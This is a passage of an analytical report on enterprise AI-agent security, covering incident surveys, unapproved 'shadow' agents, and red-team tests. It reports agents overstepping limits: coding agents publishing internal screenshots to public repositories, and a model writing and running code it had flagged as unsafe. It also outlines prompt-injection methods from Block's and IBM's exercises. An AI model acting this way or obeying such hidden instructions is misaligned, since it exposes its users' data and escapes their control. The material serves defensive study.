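| Cloud Security Alliance for Token Security | 418 | Jan 2026 | An incident involving an agent or autonomous workflow in the past year | 65% | ±4.6 points |
| VentureBeat | 107 | 2026 | A confirmed breach, or a near miss that someone caught before it did harm | 54% | ±9.4 points |
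| Cloud Security Alliance for Zenity | 445 | Sept and Nov 2025 | A security incident involving an agent in the past year | 47% | ±4.6 points |
| NeuralTrust | 164 | Aug–Sept 2025 | A security incident related to agents, with no time limit | 19.5% | ±6.1 points |
| McKinsey and Stanford | about 500 | Dec 2025–Jan 2026 | An incident in which any kind of AI led to harm | 8% | ±2.4 points |

Economist Enterprise's *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026) found that 98% of organisations had experienced a "disruptive" incident related to an agent, the highest rate in these surveys. The data security company Rubrik supported the research.

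### How much of the spread chance could explain

If a survey questions *n* organisations at random and a share *p* of them report an incident, the usual 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

For VentureBeat's survey, *p* is 0.54 and *n* is 107, so the margin of error is 0.094, or about nine percentage points. If the sample were random, the true rate would probably lie between 45% and 63%. Gravitee's larger sample gives a margin of about two points.

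Chance could therefore explain some of the smaller gaps, such as the one between VentureBeat's 54% and Zenity's 47%. But the margins for Gravitee and Zenity would have to be several times larger to explain the 41-point gap between them. Gravitee's correct sample size hardly matters here, since 919 answers would give a margin of 2.1 points instead of 2.3.

The two Cloud Security Alliance surveys are useful to compare because both questioned IT and security professionals online, within a few months of each other. Their incident rates still differ by 18 points, about three times what chance would normally produce. Agents spread quickly over those months, which may explain part of the rise. The wording probably explains some of it too. Token Security says its 65% covers incidents involving "an AI agent or autonomous workflow", and many companies have automated workflows that contain no language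 model.

These margins also cover only random sampling error. They assume that every organisation had the same chance of taking part, which is far from true of any of these surveys. A survey of 10,000 people who all had a reason to answer would have a tiny margin of error and could still be badly wrong.

### What respondents counted

Suppose an invoice with hidden instructions reaches the wholesaler, but this time the finance system flags the new account number. The clerk phones the supplier, discovers the fraud and holds the payment. Has the wholesaler had an incident if it lost no money?

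VentureBeat would count this as an incident because it includes near misses. AvePoint would too, because its seven kinds of breach include malicious inputs manipulating an agent. A manager answering Gravitee's question would almost certainly say yes, and a cautious one would have said yes even if the clerk had only thought the invoice looked odd. In the Zenity survey, the answer would depend on whether the respondent considers a failed attack to be a security incident. Stanford and McKinsey would not count it, because they use a definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) that requires an AI system to have led to actual harm, such as injury, damage to property or a breach of people's rights.

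So a company could move from the 8% to the 88% without anything different happening to it.

AvePoint's list is especially broad, with seven items, so it isn't surprising that nearly nine in ten respondents reported at least one. Half (50.1%) reported that agents had improperly exposed or retained sensitive data, and almost as many reported manipulated agents. But the list also includes "shadow" identities that someone created or misused, and logs too poor to support an investigation. Both are weaknesses, and poor logs would have hurt the wholesaler badly, but most people wouldn't call poor logs a breach.

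It is also unclear whether an agent exceeding its permissions counts as an incident. In the Zenity survey, 53% of organisations said this had happened, but only 47% reported a security incident in the past year, so at least some of them didn't regard it as one. Mascellino (2026) reported a higher share from the research firm EMA in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*. Zenity's chief executive called such violations "routine for 9 in 10 organizations". The closest figure in the survey is the 8% of respondents who said their agents never exceed their permissions, and the remaining 92% would include anyone who didn't know.

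Company-level incident rates also depend on how many agents each company has. If every agent independently had a 5% chance of causing an incident in a given year, a company with two agents would have about a 10% chance of at least one incident. A company with 37 agents, Gravitee's average, would have about an 85% chance (1 − 0.95³⁷), even though its agents would be just as safe. A high rate among big companies may therefore mainly reflect how many agents they have. Comparing maturity would require incidents per agent, which none of these surveys reports.

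### Who answered and who paid

VentureBeat says its 107 respondents chose to take part and mostly came from medium-sized companies that were actively setting up security for agents. It describes the result as directional, not precise. People who have had a bad experience with agents probably have more reason to answer a survey about agent security. People whose companies have never used agents may not bother to answer, or the organisers may screen them out.

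NeuralTrust's low incident rate of 19.5% includes the nearly half of respondents who had not started with agents and so could hardly have had an incident. If all the incidents happened at the other organisations, the rate among those is about 36%. NeuralTrust also had no reason to make agents look safe. Its summary states that 72% of enterprises "have implemented or are scaling" agents, but in the detailed answers 10% were in full production, 4% were scaling across departments and 40% were in pilots or trials.

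AvePoint's 750 respondents were split roughly equally among healthcare, financial services and government, and among small, medium and large organisations. AvePoint or its research partner chose these quotas, so the sample covers only three sectors and doesn't represent the economy as a whole. Some answers also look odd. More than 84% of the organisations said they manage at least a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of data. Even if every organisation below that level were in the smallest third, with 50 to 500 employees, about half of that third would still have to hold at least a petabyte. Some hospitals and banks of that size might, but it seems more likely that a fair number of respondents were guessing.

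Gravitee, AvePoint, Token Security, Zenity and NeuralTrust have a financial interest in the results, because they all sell products that would help with the problems their surveys describe. Token Security and Zenity also helped to write the questions, although the alliance's analysts interpreted the answers. AvePoint's report presents software for managing agents as "critical infrastructure". This doesn't mean that anyone invented the numbers, but a sponsor can influence a result in more ordinary ways, such as asking about suspected incidents as well as confirmed ones, or putting the most alarming answer in the headline.

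But the sponsors' interests don't predict the rates very well. NeuralTrust has as much to gain from worried customers as Gravitee does, and found less than a quarter as many incidents. The figure from VentureBeat, a publisher, is in the middle. The definitions seem to matter more than who paid, though the sponsors influenced the definitions.

All this makes the high rates look inflated, but there are also reasons to think that companies miss incidents. In the Zenity survey, only 16% of respondents had high confidence that they could detect threats specific to agents, and 44% had little or none. The wholesaler learned of its fraud when the supplier phoned. If the supplier had been slower to call, the company would have truthfully answered no to all of these questions. The Stanford and McKinsey figure of 8% is probably too low for agents, both because companies miss incidents and because its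 definition is so strict. The true rate for incidents that a security team would recognise as such is likely to be well above 8% and well below 88%.

It is also hard to tell whether things are improving. According to DIGIT's *Half of Firms Report AI Agent Security Incidents* (2026), newer Gravitee research in November put the share of firms reporting such incidents at about half, down from 88% less than a year earlier. Companies may have become much better at running agents, but a change in the question or the respondents seems a more likely explanation, since companies put many more agents to work that year.

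One result does connect incidents with the quality of a company's practice. *AI Innovation Surges as Security Fundamentals Lag*, by the risk advisory firm Kroll, found that 76% of organisations had had a security incident involving AI applications or models in the past two years. The rate was 89% among organisations with very low cyber security maturity and still 54% among those with very high maturity. Good general security probably does help, since the pattern would be reversed if careful companies reported more incidents simply because they looked harder.

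### A representative survey of British businesses

The UK government's *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025/2026* avoids two of these problems, since it uses a representative sample of businesses and the government has no product to sell. It found that 31% of businesses were using AI, adopting it or considering it. Of these, 24% had practices to manage the cyber security risks of AI.

Multiplying the two gives about 7% of all businesses. The 24% is the better measure, because the 7% also counts businesses with no interest in AI, which don't need such practices. But 24% is still low. Around three quarters of the businesses interested in AI had done nothing specific about its security, although some were only considering using it and may plan to address security first.

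These results differ sharply from those of the other surveys, where 89% of organisations have a responsible-AI policy and 68% review their agents' permissions. The main reason is probably company size. Most British businesses have fewer than ten employees, so a representative sample consists largely of small firms. Gravitee surveyed people at companies with at least 250 staff, and the smallest organisations in AvePoint's survey had 50. The government's survey is therefore probably a better guide to the practices of a wholesaler with 40 employees, which would be too small for either of the others.

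The government's survey asks about AI in general, so it counts a firm that uses a chatbot to write advertisements the same as one whose agent prepares payments. The commercial surveys do ask about agents, but none separates agents a company built from agents it bought. This matters because the supplier does most of the testing on a bought agent, while a company that builds its own has to do the testing itself. An incident rate that mixes the two can't show which kind of company is doing worse. Adding one question about who built the agent involved in the most recent incident would be enough to find out.

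## What searches of company systems find: agents that nobody approved

Managers answering a survey can only report the agents they know about. Security companies search for the others in company accounts, on laptops and on the public internet. They have found staff using their own agents at many companies, but nobody has a reliable total. Most published figures either count chatbots and agents together or don't record which agents a company had approved.

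### How shadow agents arise

Most shadow agents probably begin with someone trying to save time. Suppose three people at the furniture wholesaler do this in the same month:

- A buyer uses Copilot Studio, which the company already pays for, to build an agent that reads the order database and emails suppliers about late deliveries. The company approved the platform, but nobody approved the agent.
- A sales manager installs OpenClaw on her work laptop and connects it to her email and to Slack. OpenClaw, known earlier as Clawdbot and then Moltbot, is a free open-source agent that can run commands, open files and browse the web.
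- A warehouse supervisor asks an AI coding tool for a web page that shows stock and deliveries, and publishes it. He doesn't realise that anyone on the internet can open it.

The supervisor's page is an ordinary program, not an agent, unless a language model chooses its steps. It still causes a similar problem, because someone without training put it into use and nobody checked it. OpenClaw is ready-made software, but the sales manager chose its connections and any extra skills, so she has assembled an agent that her employer never decided to build.

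Bitdefender, which sells security software, notes in its *Technical Advisory* that most people install OpenClaw with a single command and that users regularly give it broad permissions, such as access to the whole disk. In *The Clawdbot (Moltbot) Enterprise AI Risk*, Balilti (2026) describes how an employee could then connect the agent to WhatsApp and the company's Slack and ask from her phone for last quarter's revenue. The agent would search Slack and send her the answer through WhatsApp, and the security team would see none of it.

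### Where to look

A company can search in five places, and each search misses something.

| Where to look | What a search can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in grants | Outside programs that staff have allowed into their company accounts | Agents that use a copied password or only read local files |
| Network traffic | AI services that the company's computers contact | Personal devices on other networks |
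| Software on devices | Agents running or installed on company machines | Laptops the company doesn't manage |
| Platform inventories | Agents that staff built on one platform | Agents they built anywhere else |
| Scans of the public internet | Pages and agents that outsiders can reach | Agents behind a firewall, and often the owner's name |

A search can start with sign-in grants. When the sales manager connects OpenClaw to Slack, Slack asks her to approve the connection and records her approval. An administrator can list these grants and cancel any that look wrong. The platform team can also search laptops for the agent's program name or the folder it creates. Ullrich (2026), in *Detecting and Monitoring OpenClaw (clawdbot, moltbot)*, points to ready-made scripts for this. CrowdStrike's *What Security Teams Need to Know About OpenClaw, the AI Super Agent* describes combining an inventory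 of installed software with an outside scan, which helps a security team deal first with the copies that strangers can reach.

Searching by name finds only agents that somebody has already identified. OpenClaw has had three names, and an agent that an employee wrote last week may have none. Agents that act under a user's identity are even harder to find. DTEX (2026), which monitors for insider threats, warns that an agent's activity often looks like that of a legitimate user at a keyboard. It suggests looking for actions too fast for a person and for unusual copying between personal and company applications. Searching for these signs would probably also turn up a few harmless scripts.

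### What the searches counted

Microsoft's *80% of Fortune 500 use active AI Agents* (2026) has the widest coverage of large companies. Microsoft's own records show that more than 80% of the Fortune 500 had active agents built with Copilot Studio or Agent Builder, its two low-code tools, in the last 28 days of November 2025. An agent counted as active if it was in production and had at least one exchange with a user, or ran by itself at least once, during that period. A company could therefore be counted because a single agent had answered one question.

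This is strong evidence that staff at large companies assemble agents, since Microsoft measured use instead of asking about it. It is weak evidence about shadow agents, because Microsoft didn't separate approved agents from unapproved ones. In the same article, Microsoft states that 29% of employees have turned to unapproved agents, a figure it put in a headline as "nearly one in three employees". That figure comes from a July 2025 survey of about 1,700 data security professionals. They are not a representative sample of employees, and nobody searched their systems.

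Token Security's count comes closer to measuring shadow agents. Tarre (2026) reported on 29 January, in *Shadow AI assistant Clawdbot raises workplace risks*, that in less than a week the company had found employees actively using OpenClaw at 22% of its customers. The 22% is a share of companies, not of employees, so a company with one user in a workforce of 5,000 would count. Balilti, who leads a research team at Token Security, doesn't give the number of customers or say whether any of them had approved the agent. The customers also aren't typical companies, since they had bought a product for tracking agents. They may have done so because their staff were already keen on agents, or because they were more careful than most companies.

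Bitdefender searched its business customers' devices and found that employees had put hundreds of OpenClaw agents on company machines. Bitdefender doesn't say how many companies were involved. Its result supports Token Security's finding that the agent had spread from hobbyists into workplaces.

Scans of the public internet produce bigger but less useful numbers. Censys, which maps devices connected to the internet, found 21,639 reachable copies of OpenClaw on 31 January 2026. According to Tech Jack Solutions, other estimates went as low as several thousand, depending on the tool and method. The IT company Conscia put the number above 30,000. Many of these copies may run on hobbyists' own computers, so none of the totals shows how many shadow agents companies have.

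Agents that employees have programmed themselves are harder to count. The website Shadow AI Watch cites an August 2025 report from Netskope, a security company that inspects its customers' web traffic. Netskope found that users at 5.5% of organisations had built agents with popular programming frameworks and were running them on the organisation's own computers. That figure is probably well out of date, because coding agents make it much faster to build other agents and their use has grown quickly. By July 2026, Netskope found the coding agent Claude Code in use at 75% of organisations, up from less than 1% a year earlier.

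### 13,000 screenshots in public view

An approved agent can also do something nobody approved. Glow's *PixelLeak*, which a security company published in September 2026, found more than 13,000 internal images that developers' coding agents had left in public view on GitHub, a website where developers store and review code. The images came from over 300 organisations. Corvin (2026), in *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms*, gives the exact number as 343 and describes them as tech firms, though Glow's examples also include a manufacturer and a travel company.

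In each case that Glow investigated, a developer had asked an agent to prove that a visual change worked, and reviewers needed pictures from before and after. GitHub lets people attach pictures through a web browser, but the agents worked by typed commands and couldn't attach them that way. Instead, they put the pictures in a public repository, a project folder that anyone can open. Glow reproduced the behaviour by asking Claude Code to change the colour of a header in a private Minesweeper game. The agent created a new public repository for two screenshots because it reasoned that reviewers couldn't see them otherwise.

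At one software vendor, more than a dozen agents adopted the method as a standard skill within a week and uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings, some showing features that were months from release. At a manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees, the pictures included a utility company's billing records.

The security teams had little chance of noticing. In 93% of cases, the images were in a repository under an employee's own username, outside the company's GitHub account. Ordinary scanners, which read text, would also miss a password in a picture. Glow advises companies to check the personal accounts of current and former contributors to their private code.

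A list of approved agents would not have prevented this, since the coding agent could have been on it. Blocking the agents from creating public repositories would have helped more. Glow's count measures exposure, and finding a picture in public doesn't prove that anyone misused it.

The same limit applies to the pages that staff publish with AI coding tools. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that the security company RedAccess found 380,000 publicly accessible apps and other items made with tools from Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify. About 5,000 of them, or 1.3%, contained sensitive company data. Axios checked several, including one with a Brazilian bank's internal financial information. Replit and Base44's owner, Wix, replied that people often make an app public on purpose. That is a fair objection to the 380,000 figure, but it is hard to believe that a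 hospital meant to publish the summaries of doctor-patient conversations that RedAccess also found.

### Chatbots in the figures

Reports on "shadow AI" often give one number for everything that staff use without approval. *Four in Five AI Tools Run with No IT Oversight, Research Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) reports a count of tools, and many AI tools aren't agents. Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026) found that 47% of workplace AI conversations ran through personal accounts. It has a chapter on agents but doesn't count them. CrowdStrike detected more than 1,800 different AI applications on its customers' devices, according to VentureBeat, but that total includes ChatGPT as well as the agent OpenClaw.

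An employee who pastes a contract into a chatbot may leak the contract, but an agent with access to her mailbox may leak everything in it, and can also send emails, delete files or change an order while she is asleep. A company can deal with much of the chatbot problem by paying for accounts that keep its data private, but someone still has to test agents and limit their permissions. A chatbot becomes an agent once an employee connects it to her mailbox and lets it send messages.

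### Who looks after an agent that is on no list

Suppose the sales manager's OpenClaw answers customers' emails. She tried it on a few messages before turning it on. It will get no other testing, even when its model changes, because the developers don't know it exists.

The agent can use whatever the sales manager connected to it, including every customer's price list. When the finance manager reviews permissions, she sees only the sales manager's account, which looks normal.

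Then, while the sales manager is on holiday, the agent emails one customer's discounts to another. The engineer sees an email from a colleague and has no reason to suspect an agent. Even if he works out that an agent sent it and suspends her account, the agent keeps running on her laptop with copies of what it has read. VentureBeat reports that OpenClaw gives companies no central way to manage it, install security fixes or turn off every copy.

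So the sales manager ends up with all three duties, though nobody gave them to her and she may not know they exist.

### The case for a ban

Bitdefender advises companies not to run OpenClaw on their devices and to investigate any copy they find as a potential incident. Rich Mogull, chief analyst at the Cloud Security Alliance, recommends banning it altogether. "There is no security model," he said in an article that longform.social reposted.

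Companies that ban OpenClaw have good reasons. In its first scans of the public registry where OpenClaw users share skills, Bitdefender found almost 900 malicious ones, nearly 20% of the total. A malicious skill gets every permission the agent has. A ban is also easy to introduce and easy for staff to understand. On laptops the company manages, the platform team can block the program instead of trusting people to follow the rule.

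Freestone (2026) argues in *OpenClaw, the Fastest-Adopted Software Ever, Is Also a Security Blind Spot* that bans fail. When he asks heads of security whether they have scanned for OpenClaw, they often reply that they haven't deployed it. This mainly shows that a ban does little if nobody checks for the agent. A stricter ban may instead lead staff to move the agent to a personal laptop, where the company can see even less.

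Data on chatbots and similar tools offers some evidence on whether blocking works, but it is weak. BetaNews' *GenAI data policy violations more than doubled in 2025* reports Netskope data showing that nine in ten organisations blocked at least one generative AI application, yet 47% of users still used personal accounts at least some of the time. These figures don't show whether blocking worked, because a company may block one risky application and allow ten others, and we don't know how many people would otherwise have used the blocked ones.

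### The case for an approved place to build

A company can instead give staff a platform for building agents that registers each one automatically. When the buyer creates her agent, the platform would record her name, the agent's purpose and its connections. The platform team could decide beforehand which data she may connect. Microsoft, which sells such a platform, recommends a central registry that also includes shadow agents as they are discovered, so that the company can restrict or isolate them. Microsoft is still developing its own tools for this, and in August it listed the shadow AI page in its administrators' software as a preview (Microsoft, 2026).

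Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026) gives some support for this approach. Of the 492 office workers in a March survey, 52% had used AI tools without approval. As reasons, 57% named a slow or difficult approval process and 49% said the approved tools didn't meet their needs. Only 6% didn't know they needed approval, so reminding people of the policy would probably achieve little. But the most common reasons were that using their own account was easier (80%) and that their team already used the tool (78%), and a quicker approval process would only partly change those. The answers cover chatbots as well as agents, and Okta sells software for managing agents.

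The best measurements come from Netskope's traffic records for some of its customers. In 2023, nearly all the AI use it saw at work went through personal applications. By mid-2026, 56% of AI users used only applications that their organisation managed, 14% used both kinds and 30% used only personal ones. The shift stopped around March and has since reversed slightly. Many people seem to have switched because they had approved tools, but companies were also blocking applications during those years, so the approved tools don't explain the whole shift. Netskope measured AI applications in general, and neither it nor Okta tested whether approved tools lead to fewer shadow agents or fewer incidents.

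Registering an agent also doesn't test it. The buyer's agent could be on the list without anyone having tried a hostile email on it. The company should therefore use registration to decide which agents need testing before they start work. An agent that only summarises its builder's own notes could start at once, while one that emails suppliers would wait until the developers had tested it. If the buyer leaves, the platform should pause her agents until someone else takes them over.

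The wholesaler could use both remedies, blocking OpenClaw on company laptops and letting staff build in Copilot Studio with a short list of permitted connections. It should probably also promise that anyone who declares an existing agent in the first month won't get into trouble, because otherwise the sales manager has good reason to keep quiet. Once a month, the engineer could check the sign-in grants, the installed programs and the platform's list of agents, which would reveal both the sales manager's agent and the buyer's. The supervisor's web page is on another company's server, so asking him may be the quickest way to find it.

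## What happens when testers attack agents that companies built

Testers have broken into AI systems at companies that employ their own security staff. IBM researchers ran their own code on the systems hosting two commercial agents. Block's attack team compromised a colleague's laptop through the agent the company had built, and an outside firm got into the database behind McKinsey's internal AI platform. Most of the weaknesses were ordinary software faults that the builders could fix. The exception was prompt injection, which has no complete fix and often succeeds even when a person must approve the agent's actions.

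### IBM's tests of two commercial agents

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) describe two that their team at IBM Research carried out in 2025. Most earlier research had examined open-source agents, and the team wanted to know whether proprietary agents have the same weaknesses despite stricter coding standards and reviews. Both targets were products for outside users, but their builders faced the same choices about testing and permissions as a company building agents for its own staff.

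The first agent helps developers fix bugs in code they keep on GitHub, where people report bugs in posts called issues. When a developer adds a special tag to an issue, the agent reads the issue and its comments, searches a copy of the code for the cause and posts a suggested fix. If the developer has turned on editing and adds a second tag, the agent also writes the new code, which a person can review before accepting it.

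The researchers considered two attackers, one who could only read the code and post issues, and one who could also change the code. They worked on a copy of the agent kept apart from the live service. They had the agent's source code, but they believe a determined outsider could have worked out much the same information without it.

The first kind of attacker could already do a lot of damage. The agent compared each bug report with the code, but often treated the report as correct when the two disagreed. An attacker could report an invented fault and get the agent to change its own copy of the code to match. That change then influenced the repair the agent recommended. The agent also gave detailed feedback when an attack failed, so an attacker could practise on their own project before attacking a more valuable one.

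The same attacker could also take over the environment the agent ran in. The agent could use only a limited list of commands, but some of them could start other programs. The testers used those commands to run code they chose and control the environment remotely. It was poorly isolated and could reach cloud storage holding copies of other projects' code, so a false bug report on one project could expose the code of several others.

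The second target was a platform where users assemble chatbot agents from ready-made tools and can write new tools of their own. The testers found that a user could easily get from an agent into the underlying platform, which ran whatever code users or their agents supplied, with few restrictions. When the testers asked an agent for code that would give them control, the model identified the code as potentially unsafe, then wrote and ran it anyway. The tool builder didn't involve the model, so a more cautious model would have made no difference there.

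Inside the platform, the testers found security certificates, the addresses of internal services, and data from earlier sessions that later users might have been able to read. The builders had set few limits because they saw the platform as a place to experiment and assumed that users would add safeguards before using an agent for real work. That was a poor assumption, because an accountant who assembles an agent from menus can't fix weak isolation between her agent and other users' agents, even if she knows about it.

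### Why tagging an issue is not consent to everything

Eykholt and colleagues asked the development teams what protections they had relied on. One protection for the GitHub agent was a list of permitted commands. The developers had listed the commands the agent used most often in performance tests, then removed those they thought dangerous. They learned from this which commands the agent needed, but not what an attacker could do with each one.

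The developers had also relied on the company's existing cloud security, which had protected other programs well enough. But the agent's actions came from a trusted internal service, not an outside address, so the monitoring systems did not flag them.

The developers' other safeguard was user approval. The GitHub agent's developers said that users who tag an issue are "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent".

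This position has some merit. The tag prevents a stranger from starting the agent directly and shows who started it. Developers of powerful tools also commonly expect users to take some care. If someone deletes the wrong file with an ordinary program, we don't usually blame its developer.

Eykholt and colleagues reject the argument because it assumes that users understand what the agent might do and can recognise a malicious request. In their test, the issue looked harmless, but the agent also read instructions that the page did not display. Studies of permission requests have found that people stop reading carefully, but here a developer could read every visible word, add the tag in good faith and still set off the attack.

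The approval also comes too early. The developer adds the tag before the agent has chosen any steps, so she is asking for help with a bug, not approving a particular action. She may get to review the finished code later, but an attacker can take over the system while the agent is still working. The attack could also harm the owners of other projects, who never tagged anything, and she can't consent for them.

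Similarly, if the clerk at the furniture wholesaler forwarded an invoice to the accounts agent, she would be agreeing to have it processed. It would be strange to say she had also agreed to new bank details because the invoice contained a line she couldn't see.

If the employee approving a payment phoned the supplier about a changed account number, she could base her decision on information the attacker could not have altered. But she would be deciding on only that payment, so the agent's permissions and sandbox would still have to block any harmful actions she wasn't asked to approve.

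The researchers recommend limits such as tighter sandboxes, restricted network access, and checks on each tool request based on the user, the project and the sensitivity of the data. They also recommend better logs, since the systems did not always record the agent's internal steps. They reported the weaknesses to the people responsible but do not say what those people fixed.

### Whether agents have improved since 2025

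To judge whether security has improved, Eykholt and colleagues examined the February 2026 code of the open-source agent OpenClaw instead of retesting the two products. They reasoned that commercial agents often copy or build on projects like it.

By then, OpenClaw's defences included lists of approved people and tools, isolated spaces where many tools could run, and checks for problems in its settings and new skills. Its developers had also listed formal verification, a mathematical check that software behaves as specified, but they had since withdrawn the material, so outsiders could not examine it.

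The underlying weakness remained. OpenClaw's main session ran outside a sandbox by default, usually with all the user's rights. Hidden instructions in a file or web search result could in theory lead the agent to switch off its own protections. The protections were also hard to set up because rules at four levels could override one another. A user might weaken them by mistake, and an automatic audit could miss the mistake because the settings would still be valid.

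So the developers of one popular agent had added many defences without solving the main problem. This is weak evidence about proprietary agents in general, and it doesn't show whether the two products from 2025 are any safer now. The researchers conclude that typical developers can't be expected to master all this and need hardened sandboxes they can plug in. Such sandboxes would suit the wholesaler much better than another list of recommendations.

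### Block's attack on its own staff

Block's agent, goose, is open source, and the company's own staff use it for programming and other work. Block's *How We Red-Teamed Our Own AI Agent* describes Operation Pale Fire, a red-team exercise to find out how an attacker could use goose against employees. Four teams had a part in it:

- The Offensive Security team planned the attacks and carried them out.
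- The Threat Intelligence team told the attackers what malicious software criminals were using, so that they could imitate a common program for stealing data.
- The Detection and Response Team found the attack and contained it.
- The goose developers were the targets of the last campaign and afterwards helped to repair the agent.

The attackers first looked at which outside services employees had connected to goose, and chose Google Calendar because strangers could put events in it. They sent invitations containing hidden instructions and hoped employees would ask goose what was on their calendar. Goose would then read the instructions and download the imitation malware. But Google limited them to about 50 invitations a day, and after roughly five days nobody had triggered the attack.

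Block gives several reasons why the attack did not work reliably. Employees could choose from many models, and an attack that worked on one might fail on another. The same model might not follow the instructions every time. An update to the calendar connection also made it fetch the wrong dates, so goose often missed the invitation.

For the second campaign, the attackers used recipes, which are packages of instructions and settings that goose users share. Goose gave a recipe's instructions more weight than text in a calendar, and did not clearly show users those instructions. The attackers invited employees to an online meeting, presented slides as if it were internal training, and walked them through running a poisoned recipe. This fooled some employees, but a typo in the hidden instructions stopped the malware from downloading.

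The third campaign targeted the goose developers. The attackers contacted them through public channels and reported a convincing but fake bug in how recipes displayed Arabic text. An employee opened the recipe to investigate, and the program ran on the employee's laptop.

Luck played a large part in the attackers' failures. A limit on invitations, a faulty update and a typing mistake held them back, none of which Block had designed to protect goose. If Block had stopped testing after the first week, it might have concluded that the agent was fairly safe. The successful attack, a little alarmingly, went through the people who knew goose best, though investigating strange bug reports is part of their job.

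Block's monitoring flagged unusual behaviour shortly after the final campaign began. The response team isolated the affected environment, then worked with the attackers to trace events from the agent's instructions to the activity on the laptop. The company doesn't say how long this took or what the program had collected by then. The exercise is good evidence that Block could notice and contain an attack of this kind, but weaker evidence that the team could investigate a real one, where the attackers would not help.

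Several changes followed. Invitations from unknown outsiders now appear on an employee's main calendar only after the employee acknowledges them. Goose now displays a recipe's instructions and removes the kind of hidden text the attackers used. Its developers have also added a first version of a prompt injection detector. The response team improved its monitoring and added steps for AI incidents to its written procedures.

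Block concludes that no single control would have prevented the attack. This seems slightly too pessimistic, since removing goose's ability to download and run programs would have stopped it. But that would also make goose much less useful to programmers, so the company probably does need several partial defences.

The wholesaler could run a small version of this exercise by blocking outgoing payments and hiring a tester to email the accounts agent an invoice with a malicious instruction hidden in it. The finance manager would know about the test, but the clerk and the engineer would not. The company would learn whether the agent obeys the instruction, whether anyone notices and how long the engineer takes to pause the agent. If the first attempt fails, the tester should try again with different wording.

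### The checklist Block gives its developers

A red-team exercise takes too long to repeat for every new use of AI. Block's *GenAI Security Principles* explains that the company's security staff once had several hundred approval requests, too many to review by hand. The staff wrote a checklist that developers now go through while designing a system, with stricter requirements for more sensitive data.

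Block's main rule is that a language model should never decide who has access to what, because people can manipulate it. Where possible, the model should have no more rights than the person using it. Developers should treat the model's output with as much suspicion as text typed by a stranger, and should use models for actions that are easy to reverse. Block also wants people to make the final decision when the stakes are high, but it doesn't use their approval in place of access control.

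The company reports that the checklist sped up reviews, but not whether fewer weaknesses reached its live systems. A checklist also depends on developers recognizing when its rules apply. A developer who doesn't regard a shared recipe as untrusted input won't apply the rule for untrusted input to it. A red-team exercise can find such mistakes.

### The break-in at McKinsey's Lilli

McKinsey learned from an outsider about weaknesses in Lilli, its internal AI platform. Lilli is mainly a chat and search tool. According to The Stack, a technology news site, it finds relevant passages in the firm's documents and writes an answer with citations. This makes it a less typical example of an agent than goose, which can take actions on an employee's computer, but McKinsey still built it for its own staff, and more than 70% of them use it.

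CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* describes how the security start-up's AI agent got into Lilli, McKinsey's platform, without a password on 28 February 2026. The agent found public documentation for more than 200 of the addresses that programs use to communicate with Lilli, and 22 of them didn't require a login. One had a flaw called SQL injection, in which a database runs text from outside as part of a command. CodeWall says this gave its agent full read and write access to the live database within two hours.

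The database also held the standing instructions for how Lilli's models should answer and what they should refuse. An attacker could have rewritten these without changing the program's code. Consultants might then have received subtly altered financial advice, or answers containing confidential information, from a tool they trusted. CodeWall doesn't report changing any instructions.

CodeWall emailed McKinsey on 1 March, and by the end of the next day the company had closed all the addresses that didn't require a login, taken its development environment offline and blocked the public documentation. CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that McKinsey's own tools and outside testers had missed the flaw for more than two years.

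CodeWall and McKinsey describe the exposure very differently. CodeWall lists 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files and 57,000 user accounts as exposed. McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) reports that an investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, found no evidence that CodeWall or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data. A person close to McKinsey told the Financial Times (*McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*) that the files themselves were stored separately and "never at risk".

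Both accounts could be largely true. *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform. Here’s what holds up*, an independent commentary, distinguishes between data an attacker could have reached, data they opened and data they took. CodeWall's totals may be counts of records in the database, most of which its agent never read. CodeWall says it looked only at what it needed to confirm the flaws, and it published no screenshots or other proof of how far it got. McKinsey's statement addressed access to client data, but McKinsey didn't say in it how many messages an attacker could have read.

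Some retellings leave out these distinctions. *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026), a commentary from the Wharton business school's AI lab, says CodeWall's agent gained access to 728,000 "confidential files", among other things. The Financial Times describes the same number as a list of file names. File names can still reveal a secret takeover, but exposing them is much less damaging than exposing the documents.

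It's also unclear whether McKinsey had agreed to this kind of test. Price regards the company's published policy on reporting security flaws as explicit permission, and says McKinsey staff corrected his article before publication. But according to the independent commentary, such a policy doesn't automatically allow someone to explore a live database, and nobody has confirmed whether McKinsey's policy covered Lilli. The Financial Times reports that Price is CodeWall's only employee. He was looking for customers, so he had good reason to make the break-in sound impressive.

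### Old flaws and new ones

Ordinary security work would have prevented much of what the testers did.

| Target | Ordinary weakness | What the language model added |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub agent | Poor isolation and access to other projects' code | A bug report could give the agent instructions |
| Agent-building platform | Poor isolation, leftover data and an open network | The agent wrote and ran harmful code on request |
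| Block's goose | An employee trusted a stranger's bug report | The agent followed instructions the employee couldn't see |
| McKinsey's Lilli | Missing logins and SQL injection | An attacker could have changed how the models answered everyone |

The weaknesses in the middle column have well-known fixes. For SQL injection, a developer can send commands and outside text to the database separately, so that the database never confuses the two. Language models have no equivalent fix because current models don't enforce a boundary between a developer's instructions and untrusted content, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. TechRadar's *Prompt injection attacks might 'never be properly mitigated' UK NCSC warns* reports that he advises developers to assume that a model can be confused and to limit what it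 can do when that happens.

This is why McKinsey could fix its flaws in a day or two, while Block still warned, after making its own fixes, that goose and similar agents cannot effectively isolate untrusted content.

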